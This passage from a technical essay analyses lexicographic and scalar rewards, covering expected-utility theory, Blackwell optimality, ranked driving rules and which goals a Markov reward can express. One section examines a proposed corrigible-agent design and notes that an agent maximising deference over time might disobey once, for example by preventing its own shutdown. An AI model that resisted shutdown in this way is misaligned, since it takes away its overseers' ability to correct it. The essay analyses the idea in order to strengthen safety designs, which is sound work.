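If a new route has a disturbance only slightly above 3, the required weight rises. The range of battery use in the table stays at 16.

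| Smallest difference in disturbance | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 160 |
| 0.001 | 16,000 |

No finite weight w works for a menu that contains North and, for every positive integer n, a route with a disturbance of 3 + 1/n and a battery use of 25. Each of these routes should rank below North, but for any w, a large enough n makes the weighted extra disturbance, w/n, smaller than the 15 units of battery the route saves. The menu is countable, so it has a scalar representation, but not one of the form w × disturbance + battery.

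With more than two criteria, the weights grow quickly. If each criterion takes whole-number values from 0 to 999, weights of 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on preserve the priority order. With six such criteria, the total can reach almost 10¹⁸, and a standard double-precision number cannot store every whole number of that size exactly. Rounding could then erase differences in the least important criteria.

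### Checking a reward that is meant to be lexicographic

The same arithmetic can test whether a published reward matches its stated priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a method for training a language model to write research proposals. Another model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary objectives, including feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, including writing and length. The paper describes the reward as lexicographic, meaning that the primary objectives must be satisfied before the secondary ones count.

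Under the printed formula, if a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items met out of all nine. The table compares this formula, which does not preserve priority, with a weighted sum that does.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Printed reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
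| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A proposal that fails two primary items can therefore score 7, while a perfect proposal scores 5. If a proposal meets all the secondary items and improves from three primary items to four, its reward drops from 7 to 4. The secondary items count only while the primary ones are unsatisfied, which reverses the stated rule. The reward is still a scalar and gives a complete ordering, but the ordering is wrong. Proposals that differ on primary items differ by at least 1, and they can differ by at most 4 on secondary items, so any weight above 4 on the primary items would correct the ordering.

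*EvoIdeator* uses this design to stop secondary items from diluting the signal once nearly all the primary ones are met, and to provide more feedback early in training. The trained model improved on the primary items, and the paper attributes its weaker results on innovation and length to the priority scheme. But in the reported tests, its proposals met an average of about 1.5 primary items before feedback and 3.2 after. If the judge used in training gave similar scores, many proposals fell in the range where all nine items count equally, so the results are weak evidence that the priority scheme had this effect.

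### Discount factors close to 1

Long-run planning has a lexicographic rule that a single discount factor can reproduce. An agent may care first about its average reward per step over an unlimited future, and consider temporary gains and losses only to break ties. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the discounted value of a policy that depends only on the current state is

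V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

Here g is the average reward per step, and the bias, h, is the total by which the rewards exceed or fall short of that average. The factor 1/(1 − γ) weights the average and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, the policy Steady earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, Early earns 10 and then 0.9, and Slow-start earns −5 and then 1.

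| Policy | Average g | Bias h | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | −1 | 9 | 999 |
| Slow-start | 1 | −6 | 4 | 994 |
| Early | 0.9 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 909.1 |

Comparing averages first and bias second ranks Steady above Slow-start and Slow-start above Early. At γ = 0.9, Early ranks first because of its large first reward. Steady overtakes Early once γ exceeds 100/101 (about 0.990), and the whole order matches the ranking by average and then bias once γ exceeds 150/151 (about 0.993).

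David Blackwell proved in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) that every finite decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, has the highest average reward and, among policies that tie on this, the highest bias. Terms that vanish as γ approaches 1 break any remaining ties. A single discount factor close enough to 1 is sufficient to find such a policy because there are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. The values of any two either are equal for every γ or cross at finitely many points, so their ranking stays the same above the last crossing.

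The designer still has to know how close to 1 the discount factor must be. If Early's average were 0.999 instead of 0.9, Steady would overtake it only at a discount factor of about 0.9999. The result is also more limited when randomized policies are allowed. Suppose a policy follows Early with a tiny probability and Steady otherwise. Its average reward is slightly below 1, so it should rank below Slow-start. But for any fixed γ below 1, a small enough probability of following Early puts it above Slow-start. One discount factor can therefore select a Blackwell-optimal policy without reproducing the lexicographic ranking of all policies.

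### Ranked rules for driving

Self-driving cars are an example of the continuous case, because their rules have priorities and their controls vary smoothly. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, considered a ranked list of rules in which, for example, avoiding a collision comes before obeying the speed limit. Each planned trajectory gets a number for how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 meaning full compliance. The standard method minimises the violation of the top rule, then minimises the violation of each later rule in turn without increasing the violation of any rule above it.

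They replaced this sequence with a weighted sum whose weights depend on a stage number k. As k grows, the weight of each rule becomes negligible compared with the weight of the rule above it. They proved that for any two trajectories there is a stage after which the weighted sum ranks them correctly. That stage depends on the pair, and in general no single stage is late enough for all pairs, so no fixed set of weights represents the ordering. The result is therefore consistent with the proof for the lexicographic plane.

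Their algorithm therefore changes the weights gradually while it searches. All the rules influence the search from the start, which can help it avoid poor solutions where the standard method gets stuck. The standard method would find the lexicographic optimum if it could solve each step exactly, but practical solvers often find only a local optimum. The new algorithm has a similar limitation, since Penlington and colleagues proved only that it converges to points where small changes no longer reduce violations of the top rule.

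How often the algorithm reaches the lexicographic optimum depends on how quickly the weights change. In a two-rule test problem, it reached the optimum from 2.5% of 10,000 random starting points when the lower rule's weight shrank fastest, 73.5% with a slower schedule, and 100% with the slowest. If the weight vanishes too soon, the lower rule stops affecting the search before the search has reached a good region.

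Penlington and colleagues then compared the two methods in simulated traffic based on Waymo's recorded drives, using five ranked rules. In 150 ordinary scenarios, the methods tied in 117, and the new algorithm violated every rule less on average. The difference came from a few scenarios, including two in which the standard method drove off the road and stopped. In 15 variants of a harder scenario, where another car cuts in and brakes, the new algorithm did lexicographically better in 13.

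On average across those 15 variants, however, the standard method did better. The new algorithm's average violation of the collision rule was 0.0038, compared with 0.000056 for the standard method, and it was also worse at staying on the correct carriageway. In one variant, the other car pushed the new algorithm's car onto the shoulder. A designer who counts wins would choose the new algorithm for this scenario, while one who compares average violations in order of priority would choose the standard method. The ranked rules order individual trajectories, so they do not determine how to compare two planners whose results vary from one drive to the next.

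## Ranking randomised policies: expected utility and its lexicographic form

If a planner's results vary from one drive to the next, choosing it means choosing a lottery over drives. The same is true of a delivery robot that may meet a blocked street. An agent choosing between such policies has to rank lotteries, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough for that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent satisfying four axioms ranks lotteries by the average of a single number, called utility. Without the continuity axiom, the agent may need a list of averages, compared in order of priority.

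### What the four axioms do

The axioms concern an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a given set of outcomes:

- Completeness and transitivity: the agent has a complete ordering of the lotteries.
- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with a third lottery r is at least as good as the same mixture of q with r.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

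To illustrate the proof, suppose the robot's trips can end in three ways: on time, late, or in a collision with a pedestrian.

1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. Arriving on time is best and a collision is worst, so they get utilities of 1 and 0.
2. By continuity, some lottery between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as arriving late. If this lottery has a 0.999 chance of arriving on time and a 0.001 chance of a collision, arriving late has a utility of 0.999.
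3. By independence, replacing "late" with this lottery makes a route neither better nor worse. A route that is on time with probability 0.95 and otherwise late is therefore as good as a lottery with a 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.99995 chance of arriving on time and a collision otherwise.
4. Independence also implies that, of two lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, the one with the larger chance of the best is better. By transitivity, the original routes rank in the same order.

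The probability in step 3 is the route's expected utility. Another route might be on time with probability 0.98, late with probability 0.0199, and end in a collision with probability 0.0001. Its expected utility is about 0.99988, so it ranks lower even though it is on time more often. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Independence also implies that randomising over policies is never better than choosing the best of them. If North is at least as good as South, tossing a coin between them cannot be better than choosing North, because the toss only replaces North with South half the time. This argument doesn't use continuity. An agent that satisfies independence may still toss a coin to break a tie.

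### Hausner's theorem

Continuity requires the agent to accept a small enough chance of even the worst outcome in exchange for any improvement. In the example, the designer would accept a 0.001 chance of a collision to avoid being late. A designer who would accept no chance of a collision has to reject continuity, and step 2 then fails. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still give a representation, in which each outcome has a list of utilities and the agent compares lotteries lexicographically by their lists of expected utilities.

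Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof for finitely many outcomes. With n outcomes, a lottery is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, since the last probability follows from the others. If lottery p is better than lottery q, the difference p − q is an improvement. By independence, the sum of two improvements is also an improvement, as is any positive multiple of one. The improvements therefore form a convex cone that does not contain zero, so some hyperplane through zero has every improvement on it or on one side of it. The direction perpendicular to this hyperplane gives the first utility.

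Improvements that lie in the surface itself leave the first utility unchanged. They form a cone with fewer dimensions, so the same step gives a second utility, and so on. The process ends after at most n − 1 rounds, so with three outcomes the list has at most two utilities.

Chipman used such a list to model an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The second utility of ruin can be any number, such as 0 or −1,000, without changing the ranking, because the investor compares second entries only when two portfolios have the same probability of ruin. In general, adding any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one does not change the ranking.

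### When the list is finite

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's theorem with a finite list of utilities for any set of outcomes. This is correct if there are finitely many outcomes, but Blume and colleagues note that for infinitely many, the list may have to be infinite unless the agent satisfies an extra axiom. Nakamura (2000) likewise reports in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* that Hausner's axioms give an infinite list in general, and that his method does not show its length.

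The difference matters for agents that act over time, because their outcomes are histories of any length. Suppose a machine can only take identical steps, so an outcome is the number of steps before it stops. It prefers the lottery with the lower probability of stopping after 0 steps, and breaks ties by the lower probability of stopping after 1 step, then 2, and so on. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and it never ties two different lotteries. But no finite list of expected utilities represents it, because d expected utilities cannot distinguish all lotteries over more than d + 1 outcomes, and here the number of outcomes is infinite.

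To bound the length of the list, we need to limit how many times one difference in value can be infinitely more important than the next. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* groups the intervals between better and worse lotteries into classes that account for the list's levels. Nakamura gives an axiom that, together with Hausner's, holds exactly when n entries are enough. The axiom rules out a descending chain of lotteries with n + 1 gaps in value, each infinitely larger than the one after it. With n = 1, it is a form of continuity.

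### Putting safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues derive a list of exactly two entries from an axiom they call Safety First. It assumes a catastrophic outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of "on time" and "catastrophe" is as good as "late" without being better. A mixture with any chance of catastrophe is worse than "late", and one with no chance is better. Continuity still applies to lotteries with no chance of catastrophe.

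The ranking of policies follows from independence. Suppose policy A has a lower risk of catastrophe than policy B. Both carry at least A's risk, so we can cancel that much from each. Only B then has any risk of catastrophe left, so A is better by Safety First. If the two risks are equal, they cancel completely, leaving only the safe parts to compare. The agent therefore ranks policies by their probability of safety and breaks ties by expected utility given safety.

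In the corresponding list, catastrophe has utilities (−1, 0) and a safe outcome has utilities (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. A policy that is safe with probability s, and has expected utility v when safe, has expected utilities (s − 1, s × v). Using s × v instead of v doesn't change the ranking, because the agent compares second entries only when both policies have the same s.

Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved a similar result for infinitely good outcomes, such as salvation in Pascal's wager. The proof builds directly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so it doesn't need Hausner's. It also allows a hierarchy of several infinitely good outcomes, each of which adds one entry to the list. The list stays the same length even if there are infinitely many ordinary outcomes.

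### Adding up rewards over time

To extend the ranking to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Memorylessness. Under this axiom, an event either leaves the agent's preferences about the future as they were or makes the agent indifferent to everything that follows. Each event that does not end the sequence then has a reward r and a positive multiplier γ, which works like a discount factor. If the future after the event has the values (u₁, u₂), the whole sequence has the values

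(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future is safe. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 now, γ is 0.5, and the future is safe with probability 0.9 and worth 20 if it is safe. The future then has the values (−0.1, 0.9 × 20) = (−0.1, 18), and the whole sequence has the values (−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 18) = (−0.1, 18). Dividing the sequence's second value by 0.9 gives 20, which is the reward of 10 plus half the future's 20.

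A reward therefore counts only if no catastrophe follows. A robot that makes a thousand deliveries and then hits a pedestrian has the same utility, (−1, 0), as one that hits a pedestrian on its first trip. After a catastrophe, stopping to call for help also has the same utility as driving on into a second collision. A designer who wants to distinguish these cases needs more than one level of catastrophe, or a different axiom.

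The general version of this theorem drops Safety First and allows lists of any finite length. It has to assume that the list is finite, because the step-counting machine above also satisfies Memorylessness, since adding a step to the start of both lotteries doesn't change which one it prefers. The two-entry version doesn't need this assumption because Safety First fixes the length.

Shakerinava and colleagues call a decision process with such rewards a lexicographic Markov decision process. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. They first find the actions in each state that are best for the first entry and delete the rest. Every remaining policy is equally good on the first entry, so maximising the second entry is an ordinary reward problem over the remaining actions. They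 repeat this for each later entry. By contrast, in a constrained decision process, which maximises one reward subject to limits on others, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

The theorem assumes the agent discounts every entry, but the Safety First formula passes u₁ along without a discount. The conclusion still holds for Safety First if the reward multipliers are all below 1. An agent that always picks an action preserving the lowest achievable risk achieves that risk, even over an unlimited future, so the two-stage argument still works.

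An optimal policy may not exist when the first priority is to reach a goal. Suppose the robot's policies are ranked first by the undiscounted probability of ever delivering the parcel and then by discounted reward, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it waits at the depot. Waiting longer before delivering always earns more, but waiting forever means never delivering, so every policy has a better one. A deadline, such as noon, removes this problem.

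### How much a catastrophe costs

Suppose two policies both meet the goal. The careful one has a catastrophe risk of 0.0010 and an expected reward of 5, and the fast one has a risk of 0.0011 and an expected reward of 1,000. A lexicographic agent would pick the careful policy because its risk is lower, no matter how large the fast policy's reward was.

An agent with a single score could instead subtract a penalty L for each catastrophe, so that a policy scores its expected reward minus L times its risk. The fast policy earns 995 more and adds 0.0001 to the risk, so the careful policy scores higher if L is greater than 995/0.0001, or 9.95 million. If the risks differed by only one in a billion, L would have to exceed 995 billion, and no finite L is large enough for every possible difference in risk.

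Randomising can create such gaps even on a short menu, as it did with discount factors close to 1. Suppose the menu also includes an idle policy with a risk of 0.0010 and no reward. The idle policy should rank above every policy that randomises between the careful and fast ones, but for any fixed penalty L, a randomised policy that picks the fast one rarely enough scores higher than the idle policy. A penalty above 9.95 million therefore gives the careful policy the highest score but doesn't reproduce the whole ranking.

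The choice between the two agents depends on whether the designer is willing to set a finite penalty for a catastrophe. With a penalty of 10 million, the agent accepts an extra one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in exchange for more than 10 units of reward. Many people would find it hard to choose a figure, but the lexicographic agent, which has no finite penalty, gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk.

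### Exact ties are rare

The main objection to strict priority is that two policies almost never have exactly the same risk, so the second criterion seldom matters. If driving more slowly lowers the robot's risk even slightly, the robot will drive as slowly as the goal allows, however much reward it loses. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

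Estimated risks make the problem worse. Suppose two policies both have a true risk of 0.001, and an engineer tests each in a million simulated runs. Each policy will have about 1,000 catastrophes, give or take about 32, and the two counts will differ about 99% of the time. The lexicographic agent would then choose based on noise and ignore the rewards.

Ties are more common when the first criterion is coarse. For example, a designer might ask only whether a policy ever enters a forbidden area, and many policies might tie by never entering it. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small map in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe event. From one state, the agent gives up a high reward to take the safer direction. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it heads for the reward. But such ties come from the simplicity of the model, and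 a more realistic one would give the two directions slightly different risks.

### Slack can produce cycles

The usual remedy is slack, which means ignoring small differences on the first criterion. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows each objective some slack. However, slack can break transitivity when it is used as a rule for comparing pairs of policies.

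Suppose each policy has two scores, with higher being better on both, and the agent ignores differences below 1.5 on the first.

| Comparison | Difference on first score | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) and (1, 1) | 1, ignored | (0, 2), on the second score |
| (1, 1) and (2, 0) | 1, ignored | (1, 1), on the second score |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2, counts | (2, 0), on the first score |

Each policy beats one of the others and loses to the other. No complete ordering fits these comparisons, so neither a single number nor a list of numbers can represent them, and the rule does not determine a choice when all three policies are available. Making the slack smaller doesn't remove the problem, because two differences that each fall within the smaller slack can still add up to one that exceeds it.

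The agent can avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best first score available. It keeps every policy within 1.5 of that score and picks the one with the highest second score. With all three policies available, it drops (0, 2) and picks (1, 1). If (2, 0) becomes unavailable, the best first score falls to 1, so the agent keeps both remaining policies and picks (0, 2). This rule always selects a policy, but it violates Sen's condition alpha because removing a policy the agent had not chosen changes its choice.

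Fixed bands avoid both problems. If first scores from 0 up to 1.5 count as one level and scores from 1.5 to 3 as the next, the three policies have a complete ordering, with (2, 0) first, (0, 2) second and (1, 1) third. But scores of 1.49 and 1.51 fall in different bands. Bands of risk also violate independence. If all risks up to 0.001 count as equal, a policy with a risk of 0.0005 and a reward of 5 beats one with a risk of 0.0015 and a reward of 1,000. If the agent instead mixes each policy equally with staying idle, which has no risk and no reward, both risks fall below 0.001 and the second mixture wins on reward. So fixed bands give a lexicographic ordering, but not one based on expected utilities.

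### Agents with ranked safety properties

Some researchers want to use strict priority to keep AI systems under control. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that the first objective could be to keep a system inside a sandbox or to restrict its influence. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a more detailed design for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi describes the design's five utilities as lexicographic but implements the priorities as a weighted sum, so the agent still maximises a single number.

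The table gives the utilities for a single decision. The agent can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. The example weights meet Nayebi's conditions if task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 0.1.

| Utility | Values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting itself down | 34 |
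| Access to the off switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unchanged, down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals is unchanged, down to −1 | 21 |
| Task reward | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Nayebi's first theorem concerns an agent that maximises this sum exactly. Such an agent always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured side effects, and it pursues the task only within those limits. The proof replaces each forbidden move with a permitted one and shows that the total rises. With the example weights, waiting instead of acting gains 68 points on deference and loses at most 67 on truthfulness, impact and the task. The proof also assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message with zero impact.

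This is the same arithmetic as for the robot's battery and disturbance. Finite weights are enough because deference and truthfulness take only two values each and the impact penalty cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. However, the weights do not enforce strict priority in every conflict. A lie loses 44 points and completely disabling the switch loses 23 on the switch utility, so truthfulness can outweigh the switch even though it ranks lower. The theorem still holds because waiting never disables the switch, so an agent that waits does not face this conflict.

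The deference utility rewards waiting directly, so the theorem mainly shows that nothing else in the sum can outweigh that reward. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the person always approves the action. The outcome is bad even though the agent satisfies every safety condition. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that people switch the agent off whenever acting looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not harmful on average.

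A second theorem allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning. The probability of a safety failure is at most the combined error multiplied by a constant that depends on the gaps between the weights. For the example weights this constant is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 guarantees only a failure probability of at most about 11%. Larger gaps reduce the constant, but larger weights also increase the effect of errors in the utilities.

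The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. The agent maximises a discounted total, so the gain from behaving safely in one round must exceed the most it could lose in all later rounds. Nayebi says a discount factor γ below 1/3 is sufficient in the most favourable case, but the stated conditions cannot all hold unless γ is below 1/10. The gain from avoiding a side effect is at most the impact weight, while the four safety weights together exceed 4.5 times that weight. The possible later loss is γ/(1 − γ) times twice the total of the weights, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/9.

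With a discount factor that low, the agent gives almost no weight to anything more than a step or two ahead. The failure bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the error by more than a billion, so it is informative only if the learned utilities and the planning are almost perfect. These conditions are sufficient, but an agent might behave safely without meeting them. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping rewards equally in every round would also reduce the gain from behaving safely now.

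A true lexicographic comparison would remove the need for large weights, but not the conflict between rounds. An agent whose first priority is its total deference over time might disobey once to defer more often later, for example by preventing a shutdown that would end its chances to defer. A designer who wants deference at every step could instead restrict the agent to deferential actions and let it maximise task reward among them.

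## Marking the acceptable policies with a reward function

A designer can state a goal as a list of policies, which Abel and colleagues call a set of acceptable policies. They proved that some of these sets have no Markov reward that marks them, so the designer needs to know which sets do.

### Two standards for marking a set

Abel and colleagues consider deterministic policies and compare their values from a fixed starting state. Equal realisation requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to have a lower value. Range realisation only requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one, so the acceptable policies may differ in value.

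Their examples use two states and two actions. To make this concrete, suppose a robot alternates between day and night shifts, starting with a day shift, and on each shift either runs a self-check or skips it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the day shifts have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + ⋯ = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and the night shifts have a total weight of 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. The last column of the table gives each policy's value if every skipped check earns a reward of 1.

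| Policy | By day | At night | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | skip | skip | 10 |
| Night | skip | check | 5.26 |
| Day | check | skip | 4.74 |
| Always | check | check | 0 |

If the designer accepts every policy except Always, this reward meets the range standard, but no reward meets the equal standard. The equal standard requires Never, Night and Day to have the same value, so checking must be worth exactly as much as skipping, both at night and by day. Always then has the same value as the other three, even though the designer doesn't accept it.

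Under the reward in the table, an agent that finds the exact maximum always picks Never, even though the designer would also accept Night and Day. Equal realisation would let it pick any acceptable policy. The range standard suits an agent whose search stops at an imperfect policy, provided that someone checks that policy's value against a threshold.

### A goal that no Markov reward can mark

Now suppose the designer wants a check on exactly one of the two shifts, so only Day and Night are acceptable. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward marks this set, for any discount factor and any transitions between the two states.

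To see why equal realisation fails, suppose some reward makes both Day and Night optimal. Day runs a check by day and Night skips it, so both actions must be optimal by day. By the same argument, both must be optimal at night. Whether an action is optimal in a state depends only on its reward and the best value the agent can get afterwards, so any optimal action by day combined with any optimal action at night gives an optimal policy. These combinations include Always, which checks in both states, and Never, which checks in neither, so both unacceptable policies are optimal too.

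Range realisation fails for the alternating shifts because of a simple sum. Between them, Day and Night include a checked day, a skipped day, a checked night and a skipped night. So do Never and Always. For every Markov reward,

value of Day + value of Night = value of Never + value of Always.

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger.

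The argument about combining actions also shows that, under the equal standard, a reward can mark exactly those sets of policies that a designer can describe by listing the permitted actions for each state. A policy is acceptable if it never takes an unlisted action in a state it reaches. If a reward marks the set, the optimal actions in each state form the list. To turn a list into a reward, the designer can assign 0 to listed actions and −1 to all others. Skalse and colleagues used this construction for a single policy; here, a state can have more than one permitted action.

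Many viability goals have this form. In the fishery model, for example, a reward of 0 for viable fishing efforts and −1 for all others makes exactly the viable policies optimal. The self-check goal doesn't have this form, because what the robot may do at night depends on what it does by day.

Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction and the state records only its position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. In any square, these policies move in four different directions, so the list of permitted actions would have to include all four directions everywhere. Every policy would then be optimal, including those that change direction.

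*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as applying to any finite process. This is slightly too strong, because in a process with a single state, a set of policies is just a list of permitted actions, and a reward can mark any such list. But the restatement holds whenever there are at least two states and two actions. If a policy never reaches one of the states, no reward can distinguish it from a policy that differs only there. If every policy reaches every state, no reward can mark a pair of policies that differ in two states.

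### Finding the reward or showing that there is none

A designer can check a particular set with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The method relies on a policy's occupancy measure, which gives the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each count by the corresponding reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value, so the value is linear in the unknown rewards. For the equal standard, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues works roughly as follows:

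1. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall below it by at least some margin.
4. Within fixed bounds on the rewards, find the rewards that make this margin as large as possible. If the margin is positive, they mark the set. If it is zero, no Markov reward does.

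The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering its value at any step. If no acceptable policy were optimal, these changes would have to take an acceptable policy into the fringe, where values are lower. Some acceptable policy is therefore optimal. The changes that turn an unacceptable policy into this optimal one must also pass through the fringe, so no unacceptable policy is better than the best fringe policy.

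This saves a lot of work. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but a set of two acceptable policies has a fringe of at most 40. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the environment and the list of acceptable policies, but that list can be long. A goal that permits two of the three actions in each of the ten states has 1,024 acceptable policies, and for such a goal it is easier to write the reward directly. The rewards must also be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem with only finitely many possible reward values is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm.

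They used the algorithm to estimate how often some reward can mark a given set of acceptable policies. For each data point they drew 200 random sets, usually in an environment with four states, three actions, randomly chosen transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly all cases, some sets had no reward that could mark them. The share that could be marked fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike, though the researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

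When every policy reaches every state, a reward can mark a pair of policies as the acceptable ones only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies. Each differs in a single state from 8 of the other 80, so a random pair has a 10% chance of being markable. But designers don't choose their goals at random, so neither this figure nor the experiment measures how often a reward would fail to mark a useful goal.

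Abel and colleagues also report many sets that meet the range standard but not the equal one. With three actions, the two standards are equivalent for pairs of policies, so any such set must contain more than two policies. Their appendix gives the usual set size as two in one place and as random in another, which makes this result hard to interpret.

In another experiment, they tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the algorithm had designed. They used their grid with the goal square and the fire, and made the agent slip sideways 35% of the time. Both acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies that didn't quite match the acceptable ones. Neither result is surprising, because the designer had to know the acceptable policies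 before computing the reward.

### Visit counts as points in space

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, turns the question into geometry by treating each policy's occupancy measure as a point. For the self-check robot the points have four coordinates:

| Policy | Day, skip | Day, check | Night, skip | Night, check | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
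| Night | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Day | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 |
| Always | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 10 |

A reward with a threshold accepts every policy whose value is at least some number c. Geometrically, it accepts the points on one side of a flat boundary through the space. The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. Miura shows that one reward with a threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when their convex hulls share no points. This is another form of the range standard.

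The self-check goal fails the test. The point (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37) is halfway between Day and Night and also halfway between Never and Always, so no flat boundary can have Day and Night on one side and Never and Always on the other.

With several rewards, each with its own threshold, a policy is acceptable only if it meets every threshold. Miura proves that some set of rewards can mark exactly the acceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. In that case, the designer needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy, and may need fewer because a single reward and its threshold can exclude several.

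Two rewards are enough for the self-check goal. One gives 1 for each check and has a threshold of 2, while the other gives −1 for each check and has a threshold of −8. Together they require the discounted number of checks to be between 2 and 8. The Night policy, with 4.74, and the Day policy, with 5.26, meet both thresholds. The Never policy falls short of the first threshold, and the Always policy falls short of the second.

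If all the policies are deterministic, enough thresholds can mark any set of them as acceptable, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. This works because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies are corners of the set of possible occupancy measures, and a corner is never an average of other points.

Policies that use chance are harder to exclude. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin on every shift to decide whether to run a check. This policy's occupancy measure is the midpoint between those of Day and Night, so any thresholds that accept those two policies also accept the coin toss. Yet the coin-tossing robot will often check on both shifts or on neither. Occupancy measures record how often the robot takes each action in each state, but not which action it took on the shift before.

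### The axiom behind Markov rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If the preferences satisfy the four expected-utility axioms, every history has a utility, and the designer can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility. That amount may depend on everything that happened earlier, so a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference.

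This axiom requires each possible step t to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, that measures how much the step weakens preferences about what comes after it. In terms of utility, for any two futures A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, by comparing two lotteries. One gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other swaps A and B. The agent must find the two equally good. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

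u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount can vary from step to step. Given the other four axioms, the new one amounts to the Memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues with the multiplier capped at 1.

The self-check goal violates this axiom. Skipping the check at night should be better than doing it if the daytime check was done, and worse if the daytime check was skipped. But because γ(t) cannot be negative, what happened by day can weaken or erase a preference about the night, not reverse it.

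Miura suggests instead that sets of acceptable policies can violate independence. The self-check goal does so if the lotteries are over occupancy measures. Independence would then require tossing a coin once between Day and Night to be better than tossing it once between Never and Always, yet both tosses give the same average counts. If the lotteries are over histories, the designer can prefer the first toss without violating independence, because it always produces alternating behaviour and the second never does. Which axiom fails therefore depends on what the designer takes an outcome to be.

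### Adding memory to the state

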